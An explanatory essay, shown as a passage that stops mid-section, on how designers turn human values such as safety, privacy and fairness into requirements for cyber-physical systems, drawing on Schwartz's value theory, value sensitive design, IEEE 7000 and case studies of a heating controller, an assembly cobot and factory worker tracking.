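# How designers encode human values in cyber-physical systems

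## Cyber-physical systems and the points at which values enter them

In a cyber-physical system, software senses, decides about and acts on physical things, often alongside people. Examples include factory robots, automated cars, care robots and networked heating. A payroll program is not one, because it only processes data. The people who design these systems also decide, deliberately or by default, how much speed to give up for safety, how much information to collect about people, and whose wishes count when they conflict. Encoding human values means deciding such questions deliberately and putting the answers into a form that a machine can act on.

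A value here is something people consider important and worth protecting, such as safety, privacy or fairness. The values that matter in a system are those of its stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses it or is affected by it. This includes people who never operate the system, such as pedestrians near an automated car.

### From one loop to a workflow

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the work of a public group convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a cyber-physical system as one that joins computation, communication, sensing and actuation (making something physical move or change) to a physical system. The functions of such a system are also sensitive to time under this definition. For example, a brake command is wrong if it arrives a second late.

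The framework describes three flows. Information flows in when sensors turn the state of the world into data, decisions flow through the software, and actions flow out when motors, valves or signals change the world. A system qualifies if it has the decision flow and at least one of the other two. When all three are present, they form a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensor measures next.

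In an invented example, a controller manages the heating in an apartment block with 24 flats and one shared boiler. Every ten minutes it reads a thermometer in each flat, compares the reading with a target, works out how far to open each flat's radiator valve and how hot to run the boiler, and sends the commands. By the next reading the flats are warmer or cooler, and the controller repeats the process. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) starts from a common refinement of this loop, a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing around a shared store of knowledge. If that store included a record that the north-facing flats warm slowly, the controller could start heating them earlier.

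NIST lists several roles for people in a cyber-physical system: controller or partner in control, user, consumer of the output, and object that the system measures and acts upon. A tenant who sets the thermostat, enjoys the warmth and has a sensor on the living-room wall fills three of these roles at once, which is a large part of why heating systems raise privacy concerns.

Control loops rarely run alone. In NIST's example of smart traffic, a controller at an intersection measures local traffic and sets the signals. It also sends its data to a regional centre, which adds weather forecasts, large public events and accident reports, works out a regional traffic pattern, and sends instructions back to the intersections and advice to vehicles. One loop's output becomes another loop's target, and the chain forms an automated workflow. The regional centre's objectives include less delay, less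 air and noise pollution, more safety and lower energy use. These objectives conflict. Diverting cars from a jammed main road reduces delay but moves the noise to a side street. The controller at the side-street junction receives only a new target, with no record of the trade-off behind it. Interacting subsystems can also produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, such as a traffic jam, so a designer who checks each loop separately may miss how the workflow affects people.

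### Values, preferences, norms and requirements

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a machine should align with. It is better to distinguish these terms, because what they refer to can differ in practice.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's or a group's life. Security and independence are values in this sense, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. A preference is a priority among particular options, such as a tenant's wish for 23 °C this evening rather than 20 °C. That preference alone doesn't show whether the tenant would still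 want 23 °C if it left the neighbour cold.

A norm states what should or should not be done. It is more specific than a value. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as abstract goals, while norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. "No flat should go cold to save the landlord money" is a norm. A requirement is even more specific, precise enough to build and test: "Between 06:00 and 23:00, the living-room thermometer in every occupied flat shall read at least 18 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is above −10 °C."

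Norms can look more precise than they are. *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2021) gives the example of a railway rule that a train makes an emergency stop in case of fire. Stopping on a high bridge or in a tunnel would make it dangerous to evacuate passengers. A human conductor reads the rule as leaving some choice about when to stop, but if a train has no conductor, someone has to write down how that choice should be made.

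A requirement also captures a value only imperfectly. The thermometer reading is a measurable proxy for comfort, and a frail tenant beside a draughty window may be miserable even when the room meets the 18 °C requirement. It therefore helps to record the value next to the requirement. Pfister, drawing on earlier work by Whittle and colleagues, treats values as the "why" of a requirement, and an engineer who knows why the 18 °C figure exists can tell when it no longer ensures comfort. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, build this link into their method by modelling values as goals in their own right, alongside the goals for what the system does and how it adapts, and deriving requirements from them.

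### Schwartz's map of values

Designers cannot list every value that might matter, but Schwartz offers a shorter list of ten types of value, grouped by the goal behind them. According to Schwartz's theory, all people and societies have to meet the needs of the body, coordinate with others, and ensure that groups survive. They express these needs to one another as values.

| Group | Types of value and their goals | Opposed group |
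|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that upset others); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |
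| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close by); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Shared by openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) | None of its own |

The value types form a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action tends to serve both. For example, seeking personal success also tends to strengthen one's standing over others. Values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one hinders the other. Seeking personal success is likely to get in the way of helping people in need, and seeking novelty undermines old customs.

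The evidence for this picture is broad but uneven. The original study, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), covered 20 countries. By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, but 83 of those samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students, and he limits the test to contemporary literate cultures. The survey asks people to rate 56 single values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Of these, 52 represent the ten types and four were included to test for a possible eleventh, spirituality. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, with 88 samples from 40 countries, confirmed the ten types but found that about 16% of single values in the average sample diverged from their expected type. The circle is a continuum with fuzzy boundaries, so it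 need not be divided into ten, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided it into 19 in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

The circular map of values is mainly useful to designers as a reminder to consider the values opposite the one they are serving. Pfister discusses smart factories that track workers' position, movement or breathing so that the system can detect an accident and send help. Such tracking serves security, but constant monitoring threatens self-direction, which lies opposite security on the circle. Some requirements engineers go further and score how badly two values conflict by their distance around the circle.

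The map does not show which value should take priority. Schwartz's survey does not make people decide this either. It asks them to rate values rather than rank them, partly because people making choices are only loosely aware that their values compete, and often avoid weighing one directly against another. A controller that heats 24 flats from one boiler cannot avoid these trade-offs.

### Where values enter the heating controller

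Comfort, cost, fairness between flats and privacy are all at stake in the invented apartment block. On Schwartz's map, comfort is mostly hedonism, though for a frail tenant it is closer to security. Fairness belongs with universalism, which includes equality and social justice. For the landlord, cost may be a matter of wealth, which falls under power, but for a poor tenant it is a matter of security. Privacy has no type of its own, and self-direction is probably the nearest. These values can enter the software without being named in it, through five ordinary engineering choices.

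Values first enter the system through the choice of sensors. If the installer saves money by putting one thermometer in the stairwell, the controller has no data on the cold corner flat, and the software cannot make the heating fair. A thermometer in each flat solves that. Adding occupancy sensors would cut the bill because the controller could let empty flats cool, but they would also register when each tenant is at home.

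Somebody then picks a default target temperature. A default of 20 °C reflects a judgement about whose body is typical, even though it looks neutral. It suits a healthy adult who moves about better than it suits an infant or an elderly person. Most tenants will never change the default, so whoever picks it also decides their target temperature.

The objective, meaning the quantity that the controller tries to make as small as possible, is where fairness is easiest to lose. Suppose it is

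score = fuel cost + *w* × average shortfall,

where a flat's shortfall is the number of degrees by which it falls below target and *w* is a number that says how much fuel money a degree of comfort is worth. Now compare two valve settings that burn the same fuel. Under setting A, 23 flats reach the target and the corner flat sits 3 degrees below it, so the average shortfall is 3/24, or 0.125 degrees. Under setting B, every flat is 0.25 degrees below target, so the average is 0.25. The controller picks A. Had the designer written "largest shortfall" in place of "average shortfall", the figures would be 3 for A and 0.25 for B, and the controller would pick B. One word in the objective decides whether a household spends the winter in the cold, and a programmer could easily choose that word without thinking of it as an ethical decision at all.

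Values also enter at a fourth point, the storage of data. The software needs only recent readings to control the valves. Two years of readings would help the landlord find a failing pump and divide the bill by use, which many tenants would call fair, but they would also show when each tenant goes away. New uses of old data are normal for these systems. NIST cites energy-use records that are later used to diagnose faulty equipment. A decision about how long to keep the readings is therefore partly a decision about uses that nobody has yet proposed.

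The last point is the right to override. Suppose a tenant may raise the target temperature by 2 degrees for three hours. On a mild day, this uses a little more fuel and gives tenants some control over their own homes. On the coldest night of the year, when the boiler is already at full output, it leaves less heat for other flats. The designer has to decide whether the override still works then, who can cancel it, and whether the neighbours are told.

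### The designer's conduct and the machine's

People in this field use "ethics" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Trentesaux and Karnouskos distinguish "ethical design of systems", which concerns how engineers behave, from "design of ethical systems", which concerns how the finished machine behaves. For example, a rule against designing a system that discloses personal data applies to the researchers, while a rule against harming humans applies to the robot, or at least to its software.

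Khargonekar and Sampath, in *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, write mostly about conduct. They start from professional codes, such as the American engineers' duty to put public safety, health and welfare first, and ask what individuals, companies and governments should do at each stage of a technology's development. Their clearest case is the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. According to press reports they quote, a senior Boeing engineer filed an internal complaint alleging that the company had rejected a safety system to minimise costs. If the allegation is right, managers settled a conflict between safety and cost before any software could affect the outcome.

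An honest engineer could write the averaging objective above, so ethical conduct by designers does not guarantee that a system will behave well. Trentesaux and Karnouskos treat such conduct as a necessary condition and concentrate on the machine. They define an autonomous industrial system as behaving ethically if its overall emergent behaviour meets the ethical expectations of all the stakeholders it involves or affects. They concede that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole. In the apartment block, for example, the top floor may freeze if all 24 tenants use a reasonable override on the same evening. They also concede that stakeholders contradict one another, so meeting everyone's expectations requires either a consensus or an order of precedence, such as putting the law above personal religious preferences. The definition identifies the conflict between the corner flat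 and the landlord but does not resolve it.

### Alignment as a continuing process

"Value alignment" is the usual name for getting a machine to act in accordance with human values. McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions in the literature were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Drawing on 172 papers, 85 of which they analysed in full, they define alignment as an ongoing process of identifying, operationalising and calibrating values. Identifying includes finding out what people value and reconciling their differences. Operationalising means turning those values into goals, norms or design features for a particular context. Calibrating means detecting when the system no longer matches people's values and correcting the mismatch.

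The argument for calling this a process is that the relevant values keep changing. A care robot may need to act on different values with a patient than with a family member, so it may have to switch as it moves between rooms. Over months or years the stakeholders change, as when a couple in the apartment block have a baby or a flat gets a new owner. Over decades societies revise what they think a value requires. A controller that suited everyone when it was installed can therefore become misaligned even if its code has no faults.

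An engineer might fairly object that a process with no end has no pass mark, and a physical machine needs one before it is used near people. The reviewers leave open how often to reassess a system and what to do when it fails. They also report that the papers they read neglected calibration, which their definition adds to the usual account. Their sample is limited too, since it stops at November 2023 and has, as they say, a mostly Western outlook. They searched only for papers tagged as computer science, so the sample probably includes few papers from control engineering, the field behind many physical machines.

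The definition still applies well to cyber-physical systems, where value alignment is the continuing work of finding out which of the stakeholders' values are relevant, making the system act on those values in its operating conditions, and correcting it when its behaviour or their values change. McKinlay and colleagues accept that a system may be misaligned with some people's values where the harm is slight and those people have alternatives, but a tenant with one radiator usually has none.

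Values enter a machine's behaviour in several stages. Designers first find out whose values matter and what those values are, for instance through value sensitive design, a method for bringing stakeholders' values into design work from the start. Engineers turn the values into requirements. They then express the requirements as rules, priorities or weights, or have the software learn an objective from examples. Other software may monitor the running system and block actions that break a rule. Testers check whether the behaviour meets the specification and whether the specification matches what people wanted. If either check fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

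## Finding out whose values matter and what they are

Value sensitive design is the best-known method for finding out stakeholders' values. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mainly for information systems. They argued that technology is never neutral, so designers should investigate the values at stake early and keep doing so as the design changes.

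The method divides stakeholders into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without interacting with it. *A value sensitive design approach for designing AI-based worker assistance systems* (Vernim, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small drone. Its pilot is a direct stakeholder, and a bystander who dislikes the noise and the loss of privacy is an indirect one. In the invented apartment block, the tenants are direct stakeholders, and the people next door who breathe the boiler's exhaust are indirect ones.

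### Three kinds of investigation

A conceptual investigation starts from an outline of the system and from what philosophers and lawyers have written about the values involved. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, which applies the method on paper to automated cars, lists questions to ask, such as who the stakeholders are, which values the technology affects, and where those values conflict. The investigation produces working definitions of the values and lists of stakeholders and expected conflicts. For the heating system, the designers would have to decide whether "fair" means equal temperatures, equal bills or equal comfort.

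In an empirical investigation, designers take these definitions to the stakeholders through interviews, surveys, sketching exercises or observation. They gather evidence of what people value, how they rank those values, and where their behaviour differs from what they say. For example, tenants might call privacy essential and then accept occupancy sensors in exchange for a lower bill. To avoid relying on what people say, some researchers watch how they act in simulated traffic conflicts or use software to infer values from behaviour.

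One way to use the answers is called "value dams and flows". The designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam), then favour the remaining options that many people like (a flow). If three of the 24 households refuse occupancy sensors outright, the designers drop the sensors, even if the other 21 would have liked the savings.

In a technical investigation, designers may examine an existing machine to work out which features support or hinder the values, or they may start with the values and design features to serve them. In the apartment block, they might propose deleting stored temperature readings after a month to reduce the privacy risk. Each of the three investigations informs the other two, and a team can begin with any of them.

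This freedom is awkward for engineers, who like procedures that give consistent results. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator asked makers of automated vehicles to explain how they dealt with conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they supported the idea but had no engineering method for it, and a year later the regulator dropped the request. Millar, Paz and colleagues tried to supply a method in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (2020) by turning value sensitive design into a four-hour workshop with fixed steps.

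Sixteen people from the automated-vehicle industry, most of them engineers, considered a car 100 feet from a crosswalk on a 25 mph road, with a pedestrian at the edge who had a 20% chance of stepping out. They first discussed, in groups and without guidance, what the car should do. They then listed stakeholders, wrote down goals and values for three to five of them, and described the tensions between these. Finally, they tried to resolve a tension by removing it (a footbridge lets both the car and the pedestrian keep moving), by compromising, or by giving up one value for the other.

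The guided groups produced much longer lists of stakeholders than in the first round, and participants said they could use parts of the method at work. This is modest evidence, because the organisers had encouraged each group to list at least 20 stakeholders, so longer lists were expected. The study also had no comparison group, and most of the evidence of usefulness came from a group interview at the end of the same session.

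### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, goes further in the same direction. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, spent five years writing it, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The method built around it is value-based engineering. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) credits value sensitive design with over 200 case studies but argues that it never gave companies a process they could follow consistently. Most of the evidence described below is not independent, because it comes from Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and her colleagues in Vienna.

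*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) gives the fullest worked example, following a telemedicine start-up from the first idea to the requirements. The start-up's doctors would see patients by video and refer them to specialists recommended by other doctors. The product is ordinary software, but a team building a robot would go through the same steps.

The team begins with a concept of operation, a rough sketch of the system's purpose, its main parts, its data flows and the setting where people will use it. The sketch includes outside suppliers, because patients will blame the start-up if its cloud provider leaks their records. The setting matters just as much. In one of the article's examples, a household robot programmed to always tell the truth answers the door to the police of an oppressive regime and reveals where a dissident is hiding.

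The team then lists the stakeholders and finds people to represent them. The start-up's list had 20 entries, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors with too little reputation to be recommended. The representatives answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have for direct and indirect stakeholders? (utilitarianism)
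- What would widespread use do to people's character? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the affected values are so important that you would want everyone to protect them? (duty ethics)

The standard encourages a fourth question, based on the ethical tradition of the region where the system will operate, but the telemedicine team used only the first three. The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Using the three questions, the team identified 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. Some harms were far from obvious. For instance, doctors who rate one another might become competitive, greedy and dishonest.

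The standard assigns the sorting of answers to a "value lead", who knows some moral philosophy and some engineering. The value lead groups them into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, which are the particular ways the system could support or undermine those values. For example, patients' anonymity and their control over their data are both qualities of privacy. In the telemedicine case, grouping the 467 answers took several days and produced 14 clusters. The team identified the core values by counting how often people mentioned them, but the article warns that frequent answers can obscure more important ones and advises checking the result with the representatives.

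Executives and stakeholder representatives next rank the clusters. The standard's seven criteria for this include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept personal responsibility for the ranking. In the telemedicine case, the top value determined much of the system's architecture. The researchers advised the chief executive to put doctors' knowledge first, which would have produced a secure platform where doctors discussed difficult cases and shared patient data. The chief executive chose equality instead, which meant a lean help desk that stored as little data as possible and referred any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist.

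Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely, so before writing requirements the value lead fills the gaps from law and philosophy. The start-up's representatives had described privacy in terms of three qualities, control, security and anonymity, and European data protection law adds others, such as the right to move one's data elsewhere. The team then writes "ethical value requirements" for each value quality, with a minimum threshold where possible, and numbers them in a register so that anyone can trace a requirement back to its value. Many of these requirements don't involve software. To support equality, for example, the start-up had to recruit specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price. For the technical requirements, engineers identify what could prevent the system from meeting each one and design a safeguard against it.

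### Results compared with ordinary planning

Researchers have applied value-based engineering to smart toys, food delivery, telemedicine and chatbots. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) uses it to identify which values a career-counselling chatbot undermined. After a project with UNICEF's Yoma platform, the platform's chief technology officer estimated that the method changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. In the telemedicine case, however, Spiekermann and Winkler report that once the business purpose was fixed, managers were reluctant to change it in response to the ethical analysis. The standard is voluntary, so it can't compel such changes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, a 2026 comparison of such frameworks, also calls it "highly developer-centric".

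The best comparison with ordinary practice is *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), a study of 71 students who planned a bike-courier app, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine system. They first drew up a product roadmap, the usual industry plan of features based on technology trends, competitors and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on ethical theories, they analysed the same product with the three philosophical questions. The researchers counted an idea from the second task only if the student had not already had it in the first.

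| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | New ideas from the ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The roadmaps did not mention a single harm. The instructions partly explain this, because the ethical task asked for harms and the roadmap task did not. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, so they had more practice and teaching by the time they reached the ethical analysis. Bednar and Spiekermann urge caution because they did not randomise the order. A fairer test would compare the three questions with a plain request to list everything that could go wrong. The study shows that an ordinary roadmap can leave out every harm, even for a toy with a camera and microphone in a child's bedroom. Because nobody built the products, it doesn't show that the longer lists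 lead to better ones.

### The assembly station in Bolzano

Vernim and colleagues apply value sensitive design to a station where a person and a collaborative robot, or cobot, together assemble a pneumatic cylinder from about 20 components. The Smart Mini Factory laboratory at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in Italy has been developing the station since 2019 and uses it for teaching and research.

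A stereo camera watches the operator's upper body and a laser scanner detects the legs. Software combines the measurements to estimate how each joint is moving, including those of the arms, legs and head. When a part of the body comes too close, the robot slows down or stops. The laboratory also plans to have the station predict the operator's next task and rearrange itself to suit. Production scheduling and quality control could use the data too. Tracking introduced for safety could easily become a record of how each person works.

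The researchers identified four groups of direct stakeholders: the operator, operators working nearby, the maintenance technician and the line manager. The indirect stakeholders were the workers' council, which looks after employees' interests, and the company's executives. The list includes nobody outside the company. For each group, the researchers described how its members dealt with the robot and with other people. This showed that operators nearby are also observed, even though the robot is not helping them.

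The researchers took three values, well-being, justice and dignity, from the value sensitive design literature, where they count as universal. To apply these abstract values to a workstation, they used research on what makes work meaningful. A British survey of 135 employees in ten occupations had found that people draw meaning from their organisation, job, task and contact with others. Of these, a workstation's designer mainly influences the task and the contact with others. Surveys in the United States and Korea suggested that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. The researchers then compared the existing workstation with these values and proposed changes.

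| Value | Existing station | Proposed redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | No attention to it | Show pictures of the finished products that contain the cylinder |
| Identity (feeling autonomous, competent and connected) | Technical aids let people work more independently than at a manual bench | Have experienced operators pass on their knowledge to new ones |
| Well-being | All information arrives at the bench, so operators and supervisors have no occasion to talk | Add headsets for talking to colleagues, and voice control of the robot |
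| Justice and dignity: inclusion | The robot's help lets people with different levels of skill do the job | Add a height-adjustable table and project instructions onto it, to include disabled workers |
| Justice and dignity: freedom from surveillance | The camera records every movement, so operators feel watched | Explain that the data will not be used to measure individuals, and show workers the same dashboards as supervisors |

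The adjustable table is a good result because it is concrete, it is cheap, and a designer thinking only about productivity might have missed it. The answer to surveillance is much weaker. The camera still records everything, and the operator gets an explanation and a dashboard. Vernim and colleagues themselves argue that knowing one's performance is being measured undermines autonomy, and they cite research linking low control over daily work to stress, depression and early death. A manager could break the promise without changing any code. A station that deleted the joint positions once the robot had adjusted its speed would protect the operator better, although it would also rule out some of the laboratory's plans for the data. The proposed headsets would also put another microphone on the worker.

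The paper does not report asking any workers what they value. It lists seven empirical methods, including interviews and the dams and flows method, but the researchers carried out only a stakeholder analysis, which identifies the groups and their roles. They took the values from published surveys of people in other jobs, and they use the term "dams and flows" for the skills a job requires. No one can know whether the camera is a dam without asking operators what they strongly object to. The researchers acknowledge that they did not strictly apply value sensitive design, and the paper does not test the redesign. It is best read as a demonstration of how to question an existing machine, and it does not establish what assembly workers would want from this one.

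### Three objections to the method

The philosopher Manders-Huits objects that value sensitive design gives designers no basis for choosing among the values they identify. The method's traditional definition of a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life, which makes it hard to tell a moral claim from a mere preference. Suppose a supervisor in Bolzano considers it important to know who works slowly, and the operators consider it important not to be watched. Both count as values under this definition, which gives designers no reason to favor one over the other.

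Friedman and her co-author David Hendry acknowledge that early versions made no explicit moral commitments, but say that the method now includes a commitment to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. Steven Umbrello, one of the researchers on the Bolzano paper, has defended the method on the same ground. These commitments help with the supervisor, since secretly ranking workers by speed is hard to reconcile with dignity, but they help less when the three values conflict, as when one camera both protects an operator's hands and records every movement.

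In value-based engineering, Spiekermann and Winkler draw on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values form a natural hierarchy, with the more lasting, deeper and more intrinsically worthwhile ones higher. On this view, respect between doctors outranks efficiency, because efficiency is valued for the sake of something else. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* similarly treats transparency in automated cars as a means to other values rather than a goal in itself.

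Sorting means from ends removes some apparent conflicts, but it can't decide between two values that both seem good in themselves, such as equality and knowledge in the telemedicine case, where the chief executive made the choice. Readers who doubt that values have a natural order will also want a reason to accept Scheler's. Some researchers would have stakeholders vote on rival rankings instead. The IEEE process does at least make named executives endorse their ranking openly, which is better than letting a programmer settle the matter by accident.

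Le Dantec and colleagues argue that researchers who start with a list of universal values will find those values and overlook others. Spiekermann and Winkler agree, and describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. The other group had no list but went to the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness was the most important value and that customers cared less about privacy if sharing their location brought an assistant quickly. The comparison is suggestive, but talking to customers may have affected the second group's conclusions more than not having a list did.

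Defenders of value sensitive design reply that the universal values are only a minimum, and that the empirical investigation brings in the rest. But this works only if someone carries out that investigation, and in Bolzano no one did. Value-based engineering changes the order of work, so that people speak first and the team then checks their answers against laws and published principles. There is a good case for this check, because a list would have reminded participants in the student study of environmental values. Those values made up only about 1% of the value ideas from the ethical analysis and did not appear in the roadmaps, even though one of the products was a delivery service.

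The third objection is that designers end up speaking for people who are absent. In the crosswalk workshop, industry employees chose which stakeholders to consider and then imagined their values. One participant complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders" and worried about personal bias. Another pointed out that the real stakeholders might give surprising answers if asked. Millar and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld guidance to keep people from picking the obvious stakeholders, and that engineers benefit from practice in making uncomfortable decisions. Engineers may well benefit, but they still don't learn what pedestrians actually value.

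Value sensitive design has some tools for this problem, such as an exercise that separates the designers' own values from those of other stakeholders. Spiekermann and Winkler go further and ask for representatives who speak for minorities, are critical of the system, and come from every region where it will operate. These representatives should be able to question any claim, the final ranking should require their consent, and feedback after launch should correct what they missed.

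These rules are sensible but hard to follow, and even the method's own researchers have used substitutes for stakeholders. According to Spiekermann and Winkler's later account, innovation management students identified 54 harms and 63 positive values for the telemedicine start-up. Its stakeholders included elderly people without internet access and uninsured people who did not speak the national language, and university students are poorly placed to know what either group would have said.

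## Turning values into requirements

Before engineers can build or test a system for "privacy" or "safety", someone has to turn these values into requirements for its sensors, warnings and stored records. This involves decisions that a list of values does not settle.

*Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory where autonomous robots operate in restricted areas. The system locates workers through a device in their protective clothing or laser scanners around the factory. If someone enters a restricted area, the system warns them, and if they don't leave within a set time, it alerts emergency staff. A manager could use the same data to see which workers take long breaks.

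### From value to norm to requirement

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed for this work. Values are at the top, norms for the particular setting are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Designers can work down from a value, or up from a requirement by asking what it is for. Suppose the factory's specification requires a reading of every worker's position once a second, everywhere in the building. If the team needs this to know when someone is near a robot, that justifies readings at the edge of the robot area but not in the canteen.

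Each step from value to norm to requirement adds new content. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by Van de Poel, uses the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper) and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. Designers cannot deduce the 450 cm² figure from the word "welfare" alone, because setting it also takes knowledge of hens and a judgement about how much space is enough.

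People can therefore accept the value but reject the requirement. Van de Poel, in lecture slides also titled *Design for values*, suggests asking whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. This is the right question, but answering it takes judgement rather than measurement. A farmer and an animal-welfare campaigner could inspect the same cage and give different answers.

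The disagreement may start even earlier, over what the value means. Van de Poel calls settling that meaning "conceptualisation" and separates it from specification because it depends much less on the setting. The Delft article criticises the usual three-level diagram for leaving this step out and proposes a fourth level for it. Veluwenkamp and Van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, also argue that people often overlook how different conceptions of a value lead to different requirements.

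Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. The table applies them to the factory, with invented norms and requirements.

| Privacy as | Norm for the factory | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (others do not have the information) | The system should not find out who a worker is unless it has to | The scanner shall detect that a person has crossed the boundary and shall not record who it was |
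| Control (people decide what to share, with whom and why) | Workers should decide whether the system tracks them | A worker shall be able to switch off the tracking device at any time |
| Contextual integrity (information goes only where people find it appropriate) | Safety data should stay with safety staff | Only the emergency team shall be able to open location records |

These requirements lead to different machines. The first keeps no record of named workers. The second lets workers remove themselves from the system, and the third keeps full records but prevents supervisors from seeing them. A worker and a manager who both say they support privacy may therefore want incompatible requirements.

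For this reason, Van de Poel suggests using the hierarchy to locate disagreements as well as to design. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters compared with others, what it means, or how to specify it. A manager who thinks privacy has no place on company premises disputes its relevance. One who accepts privacy but wants to keep records for 90 days rather than 30 disputes only a requirement, which can probably be settled quickly.

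The hierarchy does not help designers decide what to build. At the lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said the approach does not cover it. In the factory, a team that starts by specifying a tracking system may never consider a gate that stops the robots whenever it opens, even though the gate might protect workers without collecting any data about them.

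### Value tactics and traceability

A value such as self-direction is hard to turn into a testable requirement, and every team that starts from scratch has to work out how again. *Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics* (Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes value tactics as reusable intermediate steps. A value tactic is a design decision that serves a particular value and from which engineers derive requirements. The idea comes from software architecture, where engineers who want a reliable system can choose a known tactic such as a "heartbeat", a regular signal showing that a device is still running.

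Their example is a fictitious chat application, but some of its tactics also suit the factory. For privacy, which they place under self-direction, they suggest keeping user information private by default and disclosing what personal data the system stores. For independence, they suggest letting users determine their own workflow. The tactics are meant to apply to many systems, and each team works out the details for its own. In the factory, "private by default" might become a requirement that the supervisor's screen show the number of people in the robot area but not their names.

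Tactics are as open to dispute as norms. Wohlrab and colleagues list "anonymize transactions" as a tactic for honesty, because it lets people share opinions without fear of repercussions. But anonymity also makes it easier to lie without consequences. The researchers suggest giving each tactic a short description of how it influences different values, which would help a team notice such conflicts.

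The team works from the system's goals to values, then to narrower subvalues, personas (fictional but realistic descriptions of users), tactics and finally requirements. At every step it records which item led to which, a practice engineers call traceability. These records are most useful to people who missed the original meetings. If the factory later replaces its tracking devices with cameras, a new engineer can trace the supervisor's screen back to the reason for hiding names and check whether the cameras defeat that purpose.

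Tracing a requirement back to a value does not show that the requirement serves that value. The personas also simplify people, because Wohlrab and colleagues assign conflicting subvalues to different personas to keep each one free of severe internal conflicts. A real worker near robots may want to be found by rescuers after an accident but not watched on an ordinary day. If the team splits these wishes between two personas, it may favor one instead of looking for a design that satisfies both.

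The proposal is a vision paper, and its questions for future research include how to rank values, how to build a catalogue of tactics, and how the approach affects finished software. A year later, Pfister still listed a process for ranking values and a catalogue of tactics for monitoring people as future work.

### The conflict over opting out

The 2025 framework by Pfister and colleagues applies value tactics to systems that monitor people. The team identifies the stakeholders, writes personas for them, and then describes a "monitoring use case", which sets out what the system measures, about whom and with which device. In the factory, the researchers created personas for shop-floor workers, managers or supervisors, and "others", such as staff without access to the dangerous areas.

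Next, the team writes short statements of what each persona values about the monitoring. The worker wants to be able to withdraw consent to data collection. The manager wants to hold employees accountable for accidents they cause. The researchers derived two tactics from these statements, "allow opt-out of tracking" and "track which shop-floor workers enter dangerous areas". The two conflict because the system cannot track workers who have opted out.

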